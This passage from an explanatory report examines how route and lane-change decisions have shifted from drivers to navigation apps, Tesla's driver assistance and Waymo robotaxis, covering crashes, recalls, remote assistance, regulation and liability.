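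Researchers have studied the effect of navigation apps on traffic mostly with models. In 2016, Jérôme Thai and colleagues modelled the Los Angeles road network with a growing share of drivers using the apps. As that share grew, average travel times fell, but traffic rose on local streets in the cities beside the motorways. The result supports both the app companies and the residents who complain about them. Some towns have tried to keep this traffic out. In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours.

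Wildfires make the problem more dangerous. During the Los Angeles fires in December 2017, police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because they were sending people onto open streets in burning neighbourhoods. Those streets were probably quiet because residents had left and other drivers were staying away, but evacuated streets look convenient in traffic data. As on the test flight to San Antonio, the route calculation left out the danger. A service can fix this by blocking off the area as soon as the fire authorities publish a boundary, although a fast fire may spread beyond it.

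### The savings, and the risk on ordinary roads

The best available estimate of the benefits comes from Google. In 2021 Neha Arora and colleagues simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and compared the routes Google Maps recommended with those its users would otherwise have taken. Users saved 6.5 percent of their travel time, or just over a minute on a 20-minute drive. They also cut their carbon dioxide emissions, which are roughly proportional to the fuel a car burns, by 1.7 percent. Among users whose route changed, the savings were 19.5 percent and 3.4 percent. A simulation of one city by the company that sells the service is not strong evidence for the whole world, but savings of a few percent are plausible.

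Those savings are worth a lot over billions of trips, and almost none of them depend on the errors that killed people. Removing a collapsed bridge from the map does not make drivers' trips longer. Checking reports and recording the surface and width of every rural road cost money, but the mapping company bears those costs. Hardly anyone proposes giving up satellite navigation, so the fair comparison is between navigation as it is and navigation with better maps.

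The spectacular accidents may also be the smaller part of the danger. In 2020 Google said that people drove more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps. At the recent American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that much driving would involve

621 million miles × 1.2 / 100 million ≈ 7 deaths a day

or about 2,700 a year, nearly all of them unrelated to navigation. If the recommended roads were just 1 percent more dangerous than the ones drivers would have chosen, the difference would be about 27 deaths a year. The news reports that Lin and colleagues collected contained 52 deaths over roughly six years, or fewer than 9 a year. Nobody would write a news story about the extra 27, because each would look like an ordinary crash on an ordinary road. The recommended roads could equally be 1 percent safer, since fast routes often use motorways, which have fewer deaths per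 mile than other roads. *Towards Better Driver Safety* proposes including predicted road safety in the choice of route, which would address this risk directly.

### AI assistants in the car

Google began adding Gemini, its AI model, to Google Maps navigation in November 2025. Drivers can ask it to find a stop along the way, report a crash or flood by voice, and hear directions that mention landmarks as well as distances. In March 2026 Google added Ask Maps, which answers questions about places and helps plan trips. These changes mainly affect how people communicate with the service and do not correct errors in the map.

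Landmarks might help with confusing junctions like the one beside the railway track. An assistant could also warn that a route is unpaved and ask whether the driver still wants it, if someone has recorded the surface. But talking can distract a driver even when both hands are on the wheel, and distraction was common among the fatal incidents that Lin and colleagues found.

Accidents of the older kind continue. OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal* (2026) describes a family whose car went into a canal near Etawah, Uttar Pradesh, in July 2026, as they drove to a wedding in darkness and heavy rain. Five people were injured. The summary attributes the accident to a wrong route from Google Maps, but it is machine-written, and the OECD monitor that published it also repeated the mistaken message about an incapacitated pilot near Denver. The driver may instead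 have lost sight of the road.

Letting drivers report floods and closures by voice should bring in more reports, and sooner, because drivers no longer have to stop and type. This would help most on roads like the one near Bareilly, if nobody had told Google about the damage. It would have made little difference at Hickory, where a resident had already reported the bridge twice.

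## Driver assistance that decides when to change lanes and which way to go

A driver following a navigation app can refuse a bad route by not making the turn, but a car that steers itself along the route will make the turn unless the driver stops it. Tesla has given its cars this control in stages since 2018, starting with lane changes on motorways and then adding turns, forks and detours. The cars have remained at SAE Level 2 because a driver must still supervise them at all times.

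### How confirmation became optional

Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot in October 2018. Autopilot could already hold a lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, and the new feature also followed the navigation route along a motorway to the correct exit. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, gives three reasons for changing lanes: to prepare for an exit, to drive faster, and to leave the passing lane when the car is not overtaking. Only the first helps the car follow its route. Drivers could choose how readily the car proposed lane changes to drive faster. Autoblog (2018) describes settings from off to "Mad Max", in which the car proposed a change when traffic was only slightly slower than its set speed.

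At first the driver had to confirm each lane change with the turn signal stalk, an arrangement at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reported that Tesla had intended the system to make every lane change on its own but held the feature back for more validation. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, set about 10 million miles of driving as the condition for dropping the confirmation.

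Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (April 2019) announced that drivers could turn off the requirement to confirm lane changes. The car then displayed a message before changing lanes, with an optional chime or steering wheel vibration, and the driver could cancel with the stalk or on the touchscreen. This is level 6 because the car proceeds unless the driver objects.

Suppose a car changes lanes unless the driver cancels, and a vehicle in the next lane is 60 metres behind and closing at 15 metres a second. That vehicle will arrive in 4 seconds, so a driver who needs 2 seconds to look in the mirror, 1 to decide and 1 to cancel has no time to spare. If the car had to wait for confirmation, the same driver could take 10 seconds and the car would stay in its lane.

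Tesla's evidence was that drivers had covered more than 66 million miles with the feature and completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes. But they had driven only a little over half a million miles with confirmation switched off. If those cars changed lanes as often as the rest,

66 million miles / 9 million lane changes ≈ 7.3 miles per lane change

500,000 miles / 7.3 ≈ 68,000 unconfirmed lane changes

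Half a million miles is enough to find common faults but far too little to measure the rate of serious crashes. At the average American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 0.006 deaths over that distance, so a system ten times as deadly would probably have had no deaths either. Tesla also reported that both versions were comparably safe "when used properly", but this assumes that drivers catch the bad lane changes, which was in doubt.

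Seven weeks later, Consumer Reports published *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019). Its testers found that the car cut off other drivers and did not seem to react to brake lights or turn signals. "You constantly have to be one step ahead of it," said Jake Fisher, its head of car testing. According to Engadget (2019), the car also had trouble with vehicles approaching fast from behind, overtook on the right on a two-lane divided road, and sometimes failed to move back after passing. Police officials told the testers that some of these manoeuvres broke state law. Tesla replied that drivers were responsible for staying in control.

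Tesla probably removed the confirmation too soon. Changing lanes requires anticipating other drivers, which the software couldn't do, and outsiders found this within weeks. Attentive drivers could usually intervene, but removing the confirmation made it easier for inattentive ones to let a mistake happen. The evidence from Consumer Reports is limited, because its announcement gave no error rate and its testers were looking for faults.

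### Navigation inside the neural network

Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on ordinary streets. According to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, version 11 replaced the old motorway software, so cars with FSD used one system everywhere. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* web page describes a car that changes lanes, makes left and right turns and picks the forks that keep it on its navigation route. The car does not wait for the driver to confirm these choices.

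FSD runs on a neural network, software that engineers train on examples instead of writing rules for each situation. Recent versions are "end to end", meaning that the network takes in camera images and produces the steering and speed. For a long time, separate navigation software worked out the route from a map, as in other cars, and the network followed it.

This division works badly when a road is closed but the map shows it as open. The network can detect the barrier, but the navigation software keeps directing the car towards it. Tesla had begun to address this by June 2025 in version 13, for which Tessie's *Version 2025.14.9* (2025) lists dynamic routing around road closures. Version 14 followed in October 2025. According to its release notes, reproduced by Electrek (2025), Tesla added "navigation and routing into the vision-based neural network" to handle blocked roads and detours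 in real time. This makes the planned route one input among several. If the cameras show a barrier, the network can turn the car off the planned route before reaching it, and the car then needs a new route to its destination.

The blog post *Tesla FSD Reads Detour Signs in Real Time* describes a video of a Tesla that reached a closure, read a detour sign and turned right as the arrow indicated, although another valid route was available. The post is by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories and so has an interest in Tesla's success. One clip shows that the car can follow a detour sign, but not how often it gets it right.

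Cameras are a real improvement because they give the planner a separate source of information, which it lacked in the Dallas example. They would have helped much less at the missing bridge in Hickory, where there was no barrier or sign to detect. A car may also now leave a good route because it has misread a sign, such as one meant only for lorries. The driver sees only an unexpected turn and has a second or two to work out whether the car has detected a closure or made an error.

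Version 15 of Tesla's FSD went further, with navigation that learns from the routes other Teslas take, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. For now this applies to the start and end of a trip, and Tesla plans to extend it to the whole route. *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026) reports that the first release, 15.0.1, began reaching customers in November 2026, at first apparently only owners of recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada.

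The start and end of a trip are a sensible place to begin, because maps are often poor at showing which entrance to a car park is open or which side of a hospital takes visitors. Learning from real trips could also avoid errors like the one at Hickory, but it changes who proposes the route. An engineer can read and change the weight on tolls or turbulence in a cost formula, but can't do the same with a preference that a network has learned from millions of trips. If FSD drove many of those trips, the network may also learn from its own earlier choices unless Tesla excludes them.

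| System | Who starts a lane change | Who chooses the road |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate on Autopilot, 2018 | The driver, after a suggestion | Navigation software, from a map |
| Navigate on Autopilot, 2019 | The car, if the driver has switched off confirmation | Navigation software, from a map |
| FSD version 13, by June 2025 | The car | Navigation software, with rerouting around closures |
| FSD version 14, October 2025 | The car | Navigation software, but the network can leave the route |
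| FSD version 15, November 2026 | The car | The same, with learned preferences at both ends of the trip |

### What is left to the driver

The driver still sets the destination and can take over at any time by steering or braking. Most other choices now start from a default. Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10* describes how a "reasoning model" chooses whether the car ends a trip in a car park, on the street, in a driveway or at the kerb. The driver can then choose another option, which the car remembers for that destination. The driver used to make this small decision, but on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder the car now makes it and the driver can veto it.

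Vetoes do not always work smoothly. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026), a Chinese news report on version 15, Musk said that users could tap a place on the car's new three-dimensional display to direct the car there. Nedelea describes a test drive by Sawyer Merritt, who could see which parking space the car had picked but got no response when he tapped a different one. He had to take over, select the space and switch FSD back on, which took a few seconds in a car park. Taking over completely to change one decision is harder at a motorway junction. The King Air crew had a similar problem because they could cancel Autoland but not adjust it.

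The new display does help by showing the car's planned route, including which exit it will take from a roundabout. Drivers can veto a turn in time only if they know about it before the car begins it.

The owner's manual chapter, also called *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, warns drivers that they may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. The network is also most likely to need a detour in construction zones, so Tesla has given the car more freedom to choose the route in one of the places where drivers may have to take over.

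### UN Regulation 171 and the American approach

In 2019 Tesla could offer unconfirmed lane changes to American drivers immediately, but said that other markets would have to wait for validation and regulatory approval. Many countries, including the members of the European Union, apply United Nations vehicle rules, which require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. An older UN rule on steering, Regulation 79, already had separate categories for lane changes that the driver commands, that the driver confirms, and that the system makes without confirmation, but it contained detailed requirements only for the first.

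UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance. It distinguishes a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, which the system proposes but carries out only after the driver agrees, from a system-initiated one, which the system starts by itself. The original version required the driver to start or confirm every lane change. An amendment that took effect in September 2025 allowed system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier separates traffic going in opposite directions. The system must tell the driver what it is about to do, check that the driver is paying attention, and let the driver override it. The manufacturer must monitor how the system performs on the road and report safety problems to the authority.

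In November 2025 Tesla said that it would need an EU exemption for FSD as well as compliance with Regulation 171, because the rules did not yet cover some of what the system does, such as starting manoeuvres while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Even where the rules require drivers to confirm a lane change, doing so can take very little effort. Since 2023, BMW has sold cars in Germany that suggest a lane change and accept a glance at the wing mirror as the driver's agreement. This is clever because it ties approval to a check the driver should make anyway. But the car might mistake an idle glance for consent, and a driver who looks at the mirror may still miss a motorcycle.

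In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers automated lane changes or route choice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a system once it is on the road and press for a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports argued in 2019 that carmakers should have to publish validated evidence of safety before selling such features. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has tried to pressure carmakers through ratings. In 2024 it rated the safeguards on 14 driver assistance systems, and one criterion was that the driver must start or confirm every lane change. It rated 11 of the 14 poor, including both of Tesla's, though mostly because they did too little to keep drivers attentive.

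Under the UN approach, someone must ask for evidence before a handover, when it can still show whether the handover is premature. This delayed features in Europe by years, and some of them might have prevented crashes. The American approach gets useful systems onto the road sooner, but learning from their failures depends on crash records that show what went wrong.

### Crashes, recalls and wrong turns

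NHTSA's largest current source of evidence on FSD's decisions is an investigation opened in October 2025 into 2.88 million Teslas. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua article reposted by 新浪汽车, gives an initial count of 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car ran a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports describe cars changing into oncoming lanes. NHTSA also cited cars that tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite signs forbidding it. It said it would examine whether drivers had any warning and enough time to respond. By December 2025, NHTSA knew of at least 80 violations.

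Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 to address some similar behaviour with a software update. NHTSA had found, among other faults, that FSD could drive straight on from a turn-only lane.

These cases involve different kinds of failure, and only some of them bear on a handover of route choice.

| What happened | What failed |
|---|---|
| Car drove straight on from a turn-only lane | Choice of lane |
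| Car changed into an oncoming lane | Choice of lane |
| Car tried to turn into a road the wrong way | Choice of turn, possibly on a correct route |
| Car entered an intersection on red | Stopping for a signal |

Much of the recent news belongs with the last row. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that 82-year-old Stephen Field died in a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was on. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a driver's claim that version 14.3.7 did not stop at an active railway crossing. In June 2026 NHTSA began investigating a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a resident, according to *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (TechSpot, 2026). The driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. All three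 incidents matter for judging FSD's safety, but the road the car was on was not the problem in any of them.

A clearer case of a wrong turn happened in June 2025, when a Tesla turned onto a railway line in Sinking Spring, Pennsylvania. The occupants, who got out before a train hit the car, told officials that it had been in self-driving mode. If they were right, the car made the mistake while a person was supposed to be watching, whereas in the similar accident that Lin and colleagues found, a person misunderstood a correct route.

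Most crash records have no field for who chose the route. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The form has a field for what the car was doing, such as changing lanes or turning left, but not for whether the driver or the system started that manoeuvre. It also has no field for whether the car was following its planned route, had left it, or was on a road that the driver would never have picked. If the software chose a dangerous left turn over a safer route and the car crashed there, the crash would look like any other during a left turn. For years Tesla also had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions of its crashes as confidential, so outsiders could not check whether those descriptions gave the answer.

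For this reason, the small number of crashes that anyone has traced to FSD's choice of road is weak evidence of how good its choices are. Tesla's safety statistics are also inconclusive. The company reports on its website seven times fewer collisions with FSD engaged than without, but that figure covers the car and its supervising driver together, and drivers may use FSD on easier roads. Tesla also claims that version 15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, but as Nedelea points out, the company has not said how often drivers had to make critical interventions before.

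Tesla's cars already register when drivers intervene. The release notes that Tessie published describe a display of how far a driver has travelled in FSD without an intervention. If Tesla also recorded why drivers intervened, it could count how many interventions per thousand miles were due to a wrong lane or a wrong road. That would be the first useful measure of FSD's route choices, although it would not include bad routes that drivers accepted.

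### How well drivers supervise

Regulators and Tesla both rely on drivers to catch bad manoeuvres. Few experiments have isolated lane changes that the car starts by itself, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

In an experiment published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal an obstacle, either a stationary vehicle or a large bag, and the automation did not react. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 28 percent hit the obstacle, and many said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it.

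The test-track crashes are a warning about rules that rely on attention monitoring. A camera can confirm that a driver is looking at the road, but the drivers who crashed were looking at it and saw the danger. They did not conclude that they had to act. A wrong lane change may be easier to catch because the car visibly does something, whereas on the test track it did nothing. It may also be harder to catch if the car moves into the path of a fast car coming from behind, because a driver who watches the road ahead as instructed will not see that car without checking the mirror.

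Drivers supervise these systems less closely as they get used to them. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars with driver assistance to 20 volunteers for four weeks. By the end, drivers using the system that both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. It also means that a short trial with new users, such as a test drive or a week of early access, will tend to make a system that depends on supervision look better than it is.

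Requiring drivers to confirm lane changes would not solve all of this. After a thousand good suggestions, a driver may flick the stalk without looking, in which case confirmation only adds a delay. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of drivers the same faulty lane changes after several weeks of use. One group would have to confirm each change, while the other could only cancel it. The result would be more useful to regulators than another million miles without incident.

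## Robotaxis that choose their own routes

A driver supervising Tesla's software can take the wheel when it picks the wrong road, but a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. The rider names a destination, and the operating company's software chooses the route. The rider can end the trip early but can't send the car down a different street.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the main case here because it runs the largest American robotaxi service and has had to file the most official paperwork about its mistakes. Its cars are SAE Level 4. It operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

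### Who decides where the car goes

Regulators and Waymo first decide where the cars may drive. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the area, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. A map filed by Waymo shows a larger Northern California area, which the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. The CPUC (2026) ruled on the passenger safety plan for Waymo's enlarged territory in a letter dated 14 August 2026. Within the permitted area, Waymo can close roads to its own cars by changing their maps, or suspend service in bad weather.

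For each trip, the company's software assigns a car and chooses a route from the roads that remain. Waymo does not appear to have published how it weighs time, distance and difficulty. On the way, the car's own software picks lanes, goes around obstacles and changes the route if the street ahead is blocked.

If the car meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo described this work in a letter of 17 February 2026 that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. They supported more than 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove over 4 million miles and gave 400,000 paid rides. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean. For others, the agent draws a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject that path. In one of the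 company's videos, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

The agents do not drive the cars. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

Those figures work out at about 43 cars per agent. The fleet has since grown by half, to 4,488 vehicles in November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents.

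Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison between these agents and airline dispatchers, because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout and Waymo's agents do not monitor cars continuously. The distinction is accurate, but it shows a weakness in Waymo's system, because a dispatcher can notice a storm that the crew has missed, whereas an agent normally learns about a bad route only if the car sends a request. Even then, the car need not wait for an answer, and according to the letter, it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has responded.

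Waymo declined to disclose how often its cars ask for help or how many cars it assigns to each agent, calling both trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none would reveal how often remote staff step in, and that no federal standards cover their work. The report also raises concerns about transmission delays, which at Waymo are typically 150 milliseconds to an American centre and 250 to a foreign one. Delays this short hardly matter when the question is which way to go. The total time to an answer matters more, and for that Waymo gives only an average of "a matter of seconds", which could hide nights with much longer waits.

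### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes they first sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo does not appear to have published how late the replies were.

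Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that a car that loses contact can find a place to pull over by itself. Some cars still blocked traffic, and outsiders can't tell which had lost their connection and which were waiting for a person.

A small calculation with invented numbers, loosely based on the February figures, shows how this happens. The staff needed at any time are

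agents = vehicles × questions per vehicle per hour × minutes per answer / 60

On an ordinary evening, suppose each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and an answer takes half a minute:

3,000 × 1 × 0.5 / 60 = 25 agents

With 70 agents on duty, the company looks overstaffed. They could answer 140 questions a minute, and the cars send 50 on average. If the cars send questions independently of one another, that number will typically vary by about 7 (the square root of 50), so chance alone would not push it above 140.

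Suppose the power fails in a city with 600 of the cars. Each car sends a question to an agent 10 times per hour of driving, and the agent needs a full minute to understand a crowded junction.

600 × 10 × 1 / 60 = 100 agents for the dark city

2,400 × 1 × 0.5 / 60 = 20 agents for everywhere else

The company needs 120 agents but has 70, of whom 50 are available for the dark city. They give 50 answers a minute to 600 cars, so each car gets one every 12 minutes. It drives for 6 of those minutes and stands still for 6, so about 300 cars are standing at junctions at any moment. The stopped cars also block each other, as happened in San Francisco. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car independently rather than as part of a fleet.

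Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. The example mostly supports him, because a confirmation check is a sensible precaution for one car at a dark junction, and it was up to people to notice that it would not work for hundreds of cars at once. But the software determined when cars requested confirmation, so the two explanations overlap.

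Hiring for the worst hour would leave 95 of the 120 agents with nothing to do on an ordinary evening. Having the cars request help less often is cheaper. If each car drove for 12 minutes between requests, the 50 agents could just about keep up. Waymo chose this kind of remedy. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company told the fleet to pull over, returned cars to their depots in waves, and later began updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. The risk is that a car that requests help less often will sometimes go ahead when a person would have stopped it.

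A company can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut shows that remote assistance needs to be regulated. A useful rule would require each company to show how many of its cars could keep moving, or park safely, if a whole city's signals failed.

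### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

In San Francisco the cars hesitated too much. In the spring of 2026 they drove on when they should have stopped.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places the incident in San Antonio. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The filing does not mention the car sending a question to an agent. Unlike the planner in the Dallas example, which chose a dangerous route because its data did not include the storms, this car had detected the hazard, but its software responded too weakly.

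The same day, Waymo limited the route planner's choices as a first remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it depends on someone predicting where roads will flood, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

The trouble on freeways lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to June, and Rivers gives the later incident counts, citing the November recall documents.

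| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
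| 9 November | Another three |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

The filing gives two causes for the spring incidents. Some cars failed to recognise the roadworks, and others prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the roadworks. The second cause is a weighting error, like setting c too high in the cost formula for the Dallas flight.

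Seven cars made this mistake in one day. When a person misreads a row of cones, the error affects one car, but every car in a fleet runs the same software and may misread the cones in the same way. A fleet's advantage over separate drivers is that the company can close a lane to all its cars as soon as it learns that one has gone wrong. Somebody has to notice the error first, though, and no agent watches the cars continuously.

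Agents could not have kept the cars out of the work zones, because at 65 miles per hour a car covers about 290 metres in the 10 seconds an answer might take. The June remedy therefore let agents do more to help after a car has entered a work zone. It also included better ways of identifying planned roadworks in advance, which should be easier because the road authority knows where it has scheduled them.

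Waymo's return to freeways in June was probably premature. The company knew from 13 incidents that its cars could misjudge roadworks, and remote staff could not catch the error in time. It resumed freeway service only nine days after the first software installations. At the February rate, the whole fleet drives about 5 million miles in that time, mostly on city streets, which is too little to show that a rare mistake has become rarer. Waymo may have had good evidence from simulations or test tracks that it has not published. But it could have gathered more evidence at less risk by testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it is still running such tests.

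Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". If the fleet still drove 4 million miles a week, 11 incidents in 40 days would be about one per 2 million miles. That is rare, though the rate per freeway mile must be higher. Nobody has measured how often human drivers do the same. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but people were working in some of those lanes, and the DMV found that earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering them.

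After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere and filed another recall, but it had no remedy by the end of November. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards before it lifts the ban. Until then, trips that would have used a freeway take city streets, which generally have more deaths per mile.

### Police signals and a school bus

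One of the incidents behind the ban occurred on 6 November, when California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to block it. An experienced driver would have understood from the patrol cars' movements that the road ahead was temporarily off limits, although no map or sign showed it.

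On 6 November, the day of the traffic break, Waymo finished updating its software to correct a related fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

The best-documented exchange between a robotaxi and a remote agent was about whether to continue, not which road to take. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car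 drove past the bus. The preliminary account does not give the agent's response time.

Waymo and its competitors maintain that their cars will reject unsafe advice. Markey's report rightly cites this case as a reason for doubt. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In this case, the car requested help because its software could not confidently interpret what the sensors had detected, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. The report also suggests that the agent may have lacked an American licence or seen outdated video, but this is less convincing. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, and a delay of a quarter of a second would barely change the view of a stationary bus.

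The human drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, three of them before the Waymo sent its question. The agent may have taken this as a sign that the bus was not loading, though the NTSB has not reached a conclusion.

Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because of how its cars behaved around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

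### Fewer crashes per mile

Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents suggest. In its letter to Markey, the company said its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Potter reports that Waymo has more recently put that reduction at 95 percent, and the reduction for all crashes with injuries at 82 percent.

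There is less evidence from outside the company. The insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in 2024 and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on what Waymo counts as a crash. But Waymo staff also worked on the study, so it is not fully independent.

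Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of method alone, but the comparison has limits. At the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, which is too few to compare death rates. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, and an attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo also decides when and where its cars drive and can withdraw them from freeways or during floods, while human drivers often have to go out anyway. The comparison therefore has to match roads and conditions closely.

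Route choice makes a rate per mile harder to interpret. Suppose a planner avoids a difficult junction by taking a route that is 20 percent longer and has 10 percent fewer crashes per mile:

1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08

The company's crashes per mile fall by 10 percent, but its crashes per trip rise by 8 percent. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting crashes per trip between the same two places.

Most of the incidents above would not appear in crash statistics. The 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November did not raise Waymo's crash rate because nobody was hit. The rate also excludes delays, such as an ambulance losing three minutes behind a row of stalled robotaxis. Waymo's cars are probably much safer than the average human driver on the roads they use. This is consistent with the DMV's finding about freeways, because a car can be excellent at avoiding collisions and still drive where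 it should not.

### Who answers for the route

In California, the operator of a self-driving car is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. For a robotaxi, that is probably the company, since the rider has only given a destination. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, makes it easier to hold the company responsible by letting police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice is not a fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

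The law also lets officials restrict routes directly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules that implement it. Local emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, Sierra Daily News reports, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. This would have helped during the Los Angeles fires of 2017, when navigation apps were sending drivers onto evacuated streets. It would help less in a sudden flood, because an official has to know about the water before the cars reach it.

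Someone injured because of a bad route can sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product, though the product claim may fail if a court regards a ride as a service. A person whose house burned while robotaxis blocked the fire engine would have a harder case, because they would have to prove that the delay caused the damage.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the responsibility between two roles, which one company may hold. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives and must ensure that it drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. If no one in the car is in charge of it, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. Passengers are not responsible for either task. Under this scheme, the flooded road in San Antonio would mainly concern the self-driving entity, and the backlog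 in San Francisco would mainly concern the operator.

The Act does not create a separate duty to choose good routes. Driving into a closed lane is an offence whoever planned the journey, but taking a lawful road that a local driver would have avoided is not clearly either bad driving or bad operation. The courts have not yet had to decide which company would be responsible for that choice if one handled the driving and another the operation, because the Act is not yet fully in force. The British government has aimed to bring in the rest by the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before that.

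## Coding agents and the approval of plans and actions

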